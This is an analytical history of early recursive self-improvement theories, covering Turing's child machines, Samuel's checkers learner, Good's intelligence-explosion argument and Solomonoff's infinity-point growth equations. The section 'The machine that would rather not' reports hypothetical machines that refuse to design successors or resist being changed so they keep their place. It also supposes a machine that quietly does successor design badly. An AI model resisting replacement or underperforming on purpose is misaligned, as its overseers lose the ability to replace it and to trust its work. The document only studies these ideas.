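# Early theories of recursive self-improvement and the case for testing new cognitive systems

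## Learning machines, self-improving machines and why testing enters the question

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own design, or designs a successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Between 1959 and 1985 two mathematicians, I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff, argued that machines capable of this could bring about a very rapid rise in machine ability. Good called the rise an intelligence explosion. Later writers often call it the technological singularity, though they use that name for other things too. Some of them concluded that people ought to measure and test any new cognitive system before relying on it. (A cognitive system is anything, artificial, biological or mixed, that learns, reasons or solves problems.)

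### The setting in the 1950s

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes.

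Turing estimated that writing such a program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, so he suggested writing one that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter tries one child machine, sees how well it learns, and tries another. Turing compared this with evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. In that scheme a person makes all the improvements, but Turing also thought that a machine could help to write its own programs and change them after observing the results of its behaviour. He counted these among the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

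Turing also used an atomic pile as an analogy for runaway growth. Below a critical size, a neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. Above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average, then with *k* = 0.5 one idea leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 ideas in all, and with *k* = 0.9 it leads to 10. With *k* at 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. Turing asked whether anyone could make a machine supercritical. He had no evidence either way, and admitted this by calling the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

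Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) put self-improvement on a research agenda in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and "improve themselves". In a three-sentence section on self-improvement, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself in some way, that some schemes for this already existed, though they did not name them, and that the question could likely be studied abstractly. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, dated the modern phase of the field from the Dartmouth meeting.

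The decade's best demonstration that a program could improve at a task was Arthur Samuel's work on checkers (draughts). His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, after only eight or ten hours of machine play. This counted against a common reply to Turing, that a computer only does what its programmer tells it to do, because Samuel had told his program how to learn but could not have told it how to beat him.

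### Good and Solomonoff

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In December 1958, while in the Royal Naval Scientific Service, he lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the brain and perceptrons, the early artificial neural networks of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Machines that design better machines appear only on the last page. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good remarked that the cliché about computers doing only what their programs tell them was becoming less convincing. His favourite counterexample was a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which it showed in one step by observing that triangle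 AOB is congruent to its mirror image, triangle BOA. He thought some of these computer proofs were better than any the programmers would have found.

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) earned a physics degree at the University of Chicago in 1951 and later founded the mathematical theory of inductive inference, or prediction from past data. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he circulated a manuscript at Dartmouth in 1956 on "An Inductive Inference Machine", a machine that would reuse its earlier solutions to solve harder problems. His main discovery, algorithmic probability, followed in 1960. It adds up the predictions of every program that could have printed the data so far, giving a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, treats his theorems as central to algorithmic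 information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

The list of main texts on the intelligence explosion and on testing, from Good's lecture to 2010, is short. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give a longer one that starts with Turing and includes John von Neumann and Marvin Minsky.

- 1959: Good's IBM lecture, with a machine that designs a better machine.
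- 1962: Good's essay on social implications, with a guess at the date (1978).
- 1965, or 1966 in some catalogues: Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, on a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
- 1985: Solomonoff's essay on the time scale, with milestones and growth equations.
- 1993: *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.
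- 2010: *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, by the philosopher David Chalmers.
- 2010: *Measuring Universal Intelligence*, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a proposal for a test that would apply to any kind of system.

### Four things "self-improvement" can mean

These writers do not all describe the same process, and a definition of learning in Good's lecture helps to distinguish them. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it modifies the procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, of "type II", and learning of type II improves that method, "and so on". Self-improvement is recursive when it also improves whatever is doing the improving.

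Samuel's checkers program **learned from data**. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces and the freedom to move. It then compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. It used sixteen features at a time and replaced weak ones with others from a reserve of 22. This created a small feedback loop, because a better scoring formula produced better look-ahead scores for the program to learn from. The learning was impressive, but it was not recursive self-improvement, because Samuel wrote the list of features, the rule for changing the weights and the goal, and the program could not alter any of them. He also expected each gain to be harder than the last. After 28 games, people who played the program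 called it "a better-than-average player", though it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that masters could still beat.

Samuel himself, rather than the program, did the type II learning. After the first 28 games went erratically, he rewrote the learning rules so that, among other changes, the program introduced a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight. Before the rewrite, the learning version of the program won 16 games and lost 12 against a version whose scoring stayed fixed during each game. Afterwards it won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but he was fairly confident that learning had become steadier.

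Whether a program improves itself recursively by rewriting its own code depends on which part it rewrites. Speeding up its display would not help it find further improvements, but improving the part that searches for them might. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is the natural test case, since it worked with heuristics (rules of thumb for finding promising ideas) and Lenat hoped it would find better ones for its own use. Solomonoff reported that, as of 1985, Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas but had not managed to improve its own heuristics. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had likewise failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods.

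Good imagined **a machine designing its successor**, though he had no working example. In the 1962 essay, he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. This process is recursive only if the successor is also better at designing machines. If a draughts machine designed a successor that was stronger only at draughts, the process would end after one step. Good also noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it grow larger instead.

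**A research community of machines and people** can also improve the technology it works with. Solomonoff analysed the computer science community as a whole and supposed that machines joined it in growing numbers. They would help make computing cheaper, and the lower costs would let the community buy more machines. This process is recursive even if no machine ever examines its own code. Samuel and his IBM 704 were arguably a tiny community of this sort, in which Samuel did all the type II learning. The feedback becomes stronger as machines take over some of that work. Testing individual machines for the ability to rewrite themselves could therefore miss this form of self-improvement entirely.

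### What a test can be for

Testing, like self-improvement, can mean several things. A test can measure a system's ability, check that it behaves as intended, or help someone decide whether to use it. Samuel did all three with one draughts program, which could easily have done well on one kind of test and badly on another.

To measure ability he had the program follow recorded games between masters. At each turn it rated the legal moves, and Samuel counted how many it thought worse than the master's move (*L*) and how many it thought better (*H*). His score was

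C = (L − H) / (L + H),

which is 1 if the program always puts the master's move on top and 0 if it ranks as many moves above it as below. Early scoring formulas ranged from 0.2 to about 0.6. It is a clear measure, but of draughts. Many early researchers hoped for more from games: Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history according to which the first generation believed that the essence of great chess would turn out to be the core of human intellect. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, separates tests of a task from tests of an ability, where the tester wants to know what a system could learn to do. For a machine that may change itself the second kind of knowledge seems the more useful, and it is a good deal harder to get.

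A machine that learns still has to be checked against what its designers intended, because practice can make it more able without correcting a wrong aim. Samuel had to tell his draughts program that losing pieces is bad. He noted that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would play to give its pieces away, and learning would make it better at doing so. In draughts anyone can see the mistake within a few moves, because people know what good play looks like. In other tasks they may not, and Turing had already warned that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Watching a machine from outside is not always enough either. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to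 predict the answer to an untried number. Today's evaluators often face a similar problem. Hernández-Orallo observes that as AI systems become more complex, people are less able to judge them by reading the program, and testers have to rely more on behaviour alone.

Testing also requires a rule for deciding when to adopt a new system. In Samuel's set-up, the fixed-scoring player took over the learner's formula only after the learner had beaten it. At first one win was enough, but Samuel came to worry that a lucky win would pass on a bad formula, so he raised the requirement to a majority of wins. The right threshold depended on how much harm a wrong adoption would do, not on the program's ability. The decision can also depend on how scores are combined. Suppose one system scores 0.95 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 0.8 on all ten. The first has the higher average (0.855),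 but the second has a much better worst score, and which one to use depends on what the tenth task is. The adoption step can also fail, as it did during part of Samuel's second series, when a programming error disabled it.

### Why the timing of a test matters

None of this was dangerous, because Samuel could always restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. Turing's plan for child machines also relied on being able to try one, look at the result and try another. Trial and error works well when trials take little effort and mistakes show up before they do lasting harm.

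Good and Solomonoff gave reasons to doubt that this would last. Good expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many, and he wanted work on ordinary computers to go ahead partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Solomonoff pointed out that society had usually had years to get used to a new technology, and had still handled nuclear energy badly. If machine ability could rise quickly, and the rise were hard to reverse, people would need to know a system's present ability and its aim beforehand. They would also need some idea of its potential ability, meaning what it could come to do after learning or modification, and some reason to think that what they had found out about the system would still be true after it changed.

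The last item was already a problem in 1959. Samuel had to switch off his program's learning to test it on master games. In ordinary play, the program revised its scoring formula about twenty times per game, so each test score applied to a version that would be replaced a few moves after learning resumed.

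## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Samuel's draughts program could change its scoring formula, but Samuel remained its designer. Good's argument concerns a machine that takes over the designer's job. He gave versions of it in the 1959 lecture, the 1962 essay and the 1965 paper, and they differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to another. The idea seems to be older, because the 1962 and 1965 versions both refer to a book review he published in 1951.

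### The 1959 lecture

Good raised the explosion in his lecture while discussing money, since anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains has to guess the chance of success. He said that once someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can start designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that nobody would need to work.

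Good did not say how capable a machine must be to start an intelligence explosion. He also described only one round of design, though an explosion needs many. He may have thought the need for further rounds too obvious to mention.

Good gave more attention to whether people could build the first machine. He thought that within ten years electronic parts might be more reliable than neurons and a million times as fast. Evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas engineers can choose what to try next. Programs had already simulated some intelligent behaviour, with limited success. His reasons for doubt were the number of neurons in the human cortex (about five billion, on the estimate he used) and the very long time that evolution had taken. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a really useful artificial brain within a century.

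### The 1962 essay

*The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962) is a collection of what its subtitle calls "partly-baked ideas", including Good's own essay on artificial intelligence. This time he proposed a route to the first machine.

A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By latent intelligence he meant roughly what a machine could learn to do. A small lizard cannot play draughts, but he attributed this partly to its small brain. After building the lizard machine, people could probably reach the level of a baby "at many times the expense". Spending a further small percentage would bring them to "the baby Newton and better". They would then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design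 a successor.

Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. In a note, he defined this as development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He expected medicine, for example, to make major advances every month. He guessed that the cost would be 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, as quoted by Open Philanthropy, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

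The evolutionary part of this argument is weak. How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, especially if evolution is as wasteful as Good had said in 1959. Engineers were also already producing abilities in a different order from evolution. Samuel's program played draughts when nobody knew how to build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence.

The explosion doesn't depend on the lizard, though. The more important addition is that people teach the machine how it works. A baby Newton that didn't know how it was built would be a gifted scientist, but it would have to discover how to build another baby Newton before it could improve the design.

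### The 1965 paper

In the 1965 paper, Good replaced the baby Newton with an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he concluded that such a machine could design better ones. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

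He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

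Most of the paper is about how a brain stores memories and meanings, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He started from the psychologist D. O. Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large group of neurons that acts as a unit for about half a second and damps activity in the rest of the cortex. It corresponds roughly to one word or thought. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. They help determine which assembly comes next.

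One of Good's examples was A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. A single digit doesn't determine the next one, but traces of the last six can. For example, 5 comes after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Good's theory also holds that two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and that the meaning of a statement is the subassemblies it leaves active. Storing meanings rather than wordings saves a great deal of space. If each proposition had 100 wordings and the brain stored them separately, linking two propositions would require 10,000 links between wordings.

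If the subassembly theory is right, it makes the first ultraintelligent machine easier to imagine, but it doesn't support any claim about what happens afterwards. Good did not claim otherwise. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The premises

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the 1965 paper with the basic argument, which he summarises as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. Good's own statement takes two sentences and leaves a good deal out. Written out in full, and with the other two versions used to fill it in, the argument is something like this:

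1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, and at some point they will.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better at designing machines than any person is.
4. A machine that is far better at this than any person can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of its successors, for enough rounds, and quickly enough, to leave people far behind.
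6. The machines will do this work if people ask them to.

Therefore, there will be an intelligence explosion.

The third line follows from the second and the definition. Good argued for the first line and commented on the last. He assumed the fourth and fifth without defending them, and most of the argument's problems are in those two lines.

### Building the first machine

Good repeatedly changed his estimate of when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected one within a few decades. Open Philanthropy gives the date he had in mind by then.

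| Year of the guess | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (roughly 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | The baby Newton machine and the explosion | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus ten years |

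In 1962 Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine was 16 years away, and in 1970 he estimated 24 years. Nobody had built one by 2004, the end of his last predicted range. He was optimistic even for his time. Open Philanthropy reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists about machines with adult human intelligence, a lower standard than ultraintelligence. Only 27 per cent expected such machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

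These failed predictions count against Good as a forecaster, but they provide very little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. His argument is about what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine exists, and none existed in the period he was forecasting.

Good's claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence is also somewhat doubtful. He seems to assume that once a machine works like a brain, more of the same equipment will make it cleverer. But he noted in 1959 that a chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a person, and in 1965 he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many, adding, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they aren't, organisation matters at least as much as quantity, and doubling the budget may produce a bigger machine that isn't much cleverer.

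Money was another obstacle. Good estimated that simulating every neuron at ten dollars each would cost $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would pay even a small part of that before seeing the machine work. Still, he thought the machine would be worth the price. C. F. Carter had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses, though he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm instead of good.

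Good's premise looks much stronger now than it did when the dates he predicted had passed. The leading systems are very large artificial neural networks, as he expected, though they don't use the miniature radio transmitters he thought might connect the neurons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes models that did little better than guessing on difficult science questions in early 2023, and successors that outscored experts with doctorates. It also says there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. But Good's definition requires a machine to surpass everyone at everything, and a high score on science questions is still some way from that.

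In one respect, Good's definition is stricter than his argument required. The argument would also work for a machine that was bad at poetry but better than anyone at designing machines. His 1959 phrase, "good enough", was vaguer but closer to what the argument required.

### Is design only thinking?

The second premise is probably safe to accept if "design" means producing a plan. But a plan for a new kind of machine is rarely right the first time. Good wrote that people would arrive at the correct design for the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". An ultraintelligent machine might need fewer experiments, but someone would still have to make the parts, assemble them and run the tests, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up that work by the same factor.

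Good expected to teach the first machine much as one teaches a child, by reward and correction and later by talking to it. If each new machine also has to be taught, the time this takes limits the speed of the whole process. If a generation takes one day to design and two years to build and educate, ten generations take about twenty years, however clever the designers are. Good could fairly reply that the teaching would get faster. He wanted the machine to handle ordinary language with great facility so that its instructor could teach it rapidly, and so that it could later teach the instructor. Presumably it could teach its successor too. But this reply relies on a guess about how fast machines will learn, and nothing in the definition guarantees that they will learn quickly.

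### Better than any person, or better than itself

Good inferred that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design "even better machines". This follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine if he meant better than the machines people design. But an intelligence explosion requires machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, and the definition doesn't imply that it could design those.

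Suppose a group of engineers takes ten years to design a machine, and the machine, given the same brief, produces the same design in an afternoon. The machine it has designed is exactly as good as itself, even though most people would say it far surpasses the engineers at designing machines. If each successor does the same, the process produces a series of copies.

We could close this gap by assuming that the first ultraintelligent machine is the best machine people can design, and by taking "far surpass" to mean that it can design better machines than people can, as well as designing them faster. It could then design something better than the best machine people can design, and therefore better than itself. If Good had this argument in mind, it would explain why he wrote "unquestionably".

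However, the assumption fits badly with how he expected people to build the machine. He wanted a partly random neural network that would acquire most of its abilities through training. In 1959, Good said one attraction of randomness was that "it may solve some problems of design by simply evading them", and he thought people might manage to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Such a machine could be much better than its builders' design skill would suggest. It could then surpass them at design and still be unable to improve on itself, because neither it nor they would know how to design what training had produced. Teaching the machine how it was constructed, as Good proposed in 1962, would only partly help, since the builders can't teach what they don't know.

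The people who trained the machine could still tell it how they did so, and it could repeat the training with more equipment or with variations. Good's request for a "far more economical and larger machine" suggests something similar. If the machine finds a way to make its own parts at half the cost, people can afford a machine twice the size, even if no one understands intelligence any better. They would then build the larger machine to find out whether it is a better designer.

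### One person and a laboratory

Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever". This is a high standard, because the machine has to outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best engineer at engineering. But it only has to beat individuals, and people build computers in groups, so a machine could meet the definition without being better than a group at building computers.

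If a laboratory of 1,000 engineers built a machine that could do the work of any 20 of them, the machine would be better than every engineer there. But it would increase the laboratory's effort by only 2 per cent, so the next machine would arrive only slightly sooner. Doubling the effort would take 50 such machines, which would cost $25 billion at Good's central guess of $500 million each. An explosion might still follow, but it would depend on how many machines people could afford and how quickly they became cheaper, and Good mentions neither in his two sentences from 1965.

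Muehlhauser and Salamon avoid the problem with a stricter definition, in which an intelligence explosion leads to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". This better describes what people hope for or fear, but it makes the first step harder to establish, because a machine can outperform every individual long before it outperforms everyone together.

Good did not discuss the difference, but his 1962 essay contains the beginnings of an answer. Machines could exchange information directly, while human committees "have to communicate via the slow medium of speech". Good wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. The fair comparison might therefore be between a laboratory of people and a laboratory of machines, where the machines would have an advantage that no individual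 test would reveal. This argument applies only once there are many machines. Solomonoff later centred his analysis on the community, and treated the number of machines that money could buy as part of the problem.

The example of laboratories can also support Good's case. He expected that people and machines working very closely together would do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. Such partnerships can speed up machine design even while machines outperform experts at very little, so improvement might begin earlier and build more gradually than the 1965 argument suggests.

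### Ceilings and hard problems

Even if each machine can design a better one, the gains may shrink so quickly that design ability never passes a certain limit. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of design ability. They build a machine that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, which designs one that scores 187.5. If each gain continues to be half the size of the one before, no machine in the series will reach 200.

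In the 1962 essay, Good allowed for a ceiling on what machines could do. He wrote that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and similar work. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The best hope of explosive progress would then be specially bred men and women of great genius. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses attacked the problem.

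The ceiling Good described lies below gifted human ability. It would prevent the first ultraintelligent machine from existing, so it casts doubt on the first premise. A ceiling above human ability would threaten the rest of the argument, but Good came close to discussing one only in an endnote. He suggested there that any brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent.

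Good preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. Limits of this kind apply to animals and not to a machine the size of a building, but Good's explanations don't show that large machines are free of organisational limits. In another note, Good passes on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones, so in 1962 nobody could settle the matter with a small experiment.

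Difficulty can also rise without limit. An editorial paragraph inserted in the printed essay, signed "A. Ed." and presumably written by the associate editor, Alan James Mayne, says that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress. His example was psychical research, where many able scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. The example is weak, because there may have been nothing to find, but his general point is sound and also applies to designing machines. If the second machine takes one year to design, the third two years, the fourth four years, and so on, machines can keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion.

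A passage about programming is the closest Good came to arguing that progress makes further progress easier. Programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger units, and could now modify a program in minutes instead of weeks. He therefore expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years. The example is a real one, but eight years is a short time, and Good went on to say that the applications would reach a saturation point, though it was not easy to see where.

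A ceiling on improvement matters more for Good's 1965 conclusion than for his 1962 one. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive" development, which only has to be faster than any previous development in science. A few quick rounds of improvement followed by a halt could meet that standard. In 1965 he predicted that human intelligence would be left far behind, which requires room for many improvements above the human level, and he gave no argument that there is such room.

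### The machine that would rather not

Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. In 1962 he answered that the machine could simply grow, and in 1965 he added that it could acquire new equipment and "gradually improve itself out of all recognition".

The answer works if the machine can become a better designer just by adding equipment, since it then gains ability without being replaced. If adding equipment stops helping, the machine will have to redesign parts of itself, and it may refuse for the same reason as before. A machine that objects to being replaced could easily object to being changed beyond recognition.

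Some people doubted that a machine could want anything, since it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. The missile comparison is enough, because his argument only needs a machine that does the design work, whether or not it has feelings. One reluctant machine wouldn't stop the process, because its builders could try again with another. They would easily notice a refusal, but they might not notice if a machine that didn't want a successor agreed to design one and did the job badly.

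## Solomonoff's milestones and the infinity point

Solomonoff's argument depends on a machine that does research about as well as a person and costs less, whereas Good's depends on one that designs machines better than any person can. Solomonoff's five-page 1985 paper gives two equations for the growth of a research community made up of people and machines. Under these equations, the community becomes infinitely large at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called the equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity.

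### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into seven milestones. Solomonoff counted only six in his abstract, because the first was already in the past.

- **A:** the Dartmouth meeting of 1956.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including the kinds that people call creative or insightful.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Eurisko and the General Problem Solver had not got this far.
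- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and store the contents in a form it can use to solve problems.
- **E:** a machine with a general problem-solving capacity near a person's in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry.
- **F:** a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

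Solomonoff thought milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, was the main bottleneck. The theory would have to explain how a machine learns from data and from its own attempts at problems, invents and tests new concepts, and stores information usefully, and how to run all this on real computers. Few people were working on such theories. Many of the best graduate students had gone into expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of facts about one field.

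Solomonoff doubted that expert systems would lead to E because they imitate conscious reasoning. He suspected that much of the interesting thinking is unconscious and possibly works very differently. But he conceded that Japan's "fifth generation" project, which planned to put many expert systems on one very fast computer, might produce something superficially like E without a general theory.

For milestone D, Solomonoff listed three approaches: studying grammar and meaning, writing programs that respond correctly to commands, and teaching a machine English as one teaches a child, starting with simple sentences. He recommended combining them but considered learning essential, because a word's meaning changes with its context, often subtly, and he didn't think people could program all those changes by hand.

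### From one machine to ten thousand

A single machine at Milestone E would change very little. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, and he used ten thousand in his calculations. Adding one researcher to ten thousand increases the total by 0.01 per cent.

Solomonoff's solution was to copy the first machine. Training it might be very expensive, but its owners could quickly transfer the contents of its memory to a second machine, which is impossible with a human professor. Getting from E to F would then be mostly a matter of buying hardware. He thought it shouldn't take much more than ten years, since computers would keep getting cheaper and the new artificial computer scientists would help build the rest.

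At F, machines contribute as much research as people do, so the community is twice its original size. Solomonoff assumed that hardware would then improve twice as fast, with the cost of computing halving every two years instead of every four.

The feedback acts through the price of computing, so none of the machines has to be cleverer than its designers, and milestone C doesn't appear in the equations.

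### Whose dates?

An online transcriber of the paper has added calendar dates to the milestones, which makes Solomonoff's forecast look more precise than it was.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's estimate | Transcriber's dates |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely | 1986–2035 |
| C and D | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| E | Only a few years after C and D | 2001–2055 |
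| F | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2011–2065 |
| G | About 11 years, from the equations | 2022–2076 |

The transcriber took "a few years" to mean ten and used the widest range for B. Solomonoff's "as little as" also refers to the earliest something could happen, so adding five or ten years to the latest date for B doesn't give a latest date for C and D. If we use his more likely range for B and count "a few years" as three, E could have come as early as 1995. The same calculation with the larger numbers gives 2023, though he never ruled out a later date.

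### The equations

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys. Solomonoff chose units in which both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines with the same capacity as the whole human community.

The community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

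dc/dt = Rx

The second equation describes progress in hardware:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

This means that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. With only the human community at work (*c* = 1), *x* should double every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733 per year.

To get an equation for *c* alone, rewrite the second one as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. The *x* cancels:

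dx/dc = Ac/R

Integrating from the starting point, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

and substituting this into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes *c* infinite in a finite time. When *c* is large, a community twice as big grows about four times as fast, so it takes only half as long to double again. If one doubling takes four years, the next takes two years, then one year, then six months. All the doublings together take eight years, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the community is still finite at every date.

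This happens for any positive *R*, however small. At the start, c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows only because of *R*. Once *c* rises above 1, c² − 1 also adds to the growth. With no spending, *c* stays at 1 and computing keeps getting cheaper at the old rate.

The time to the infinity point, *T*, is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff gave it for three rates of spending:

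| R | Solomonoff's T (years) | T by direct integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His figures are all about a tenth of a year too long. He may have calculated them in small steps on a computer, which would tend to make them too long. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats them unchanged. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

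Someone who spends a hundredth as much waits less than five times as long. When *R* is already small, cutting it by another factor of ten adds roughly 13 years, because computing takes about that long to become ten times cheaper at the ordinary rate.

### Ten million dollars a year

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would have cost about $10 million in 1985, so a community of ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halves every four years, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 in forty years, so by 2025 the community would cost $100 million, or $10,000 per machine. He started the equations in that year. Spending $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a community per year at the 2025 price, so *R* = 0.1 and the infinity point comes about 11 years later, in 2036.

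Total spending over those 11 years is only $110 million, but it buys an infinite research community because the power each dollar buys becomes infinite.

Most of the growth happens very late. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. The transcriber counts the 11 years from milestone F, but in the equations the count starts with the human community alone. The machines match the people only when *c* reaches 2, nearly halfway through the 11 years.

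Without the feedback, there would still be a large increase in research, but not an explosion. If the cost of computing kept halving every four years regardless of how many artificial researchers there were, the same $10 million a year would produce a community 4.3 times the original size after 11 years.

The example bases the starting date on the price of hardware and assumes that somebody will have written the software by then. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) attribute to Solomonoff and others the similar assumption that people will probably develop the software within two decades of human-level computing power becoming cheap. This assumption fits the worked example better than the rest of Solomonoff's paper, where he treats theory as the bottleneck.

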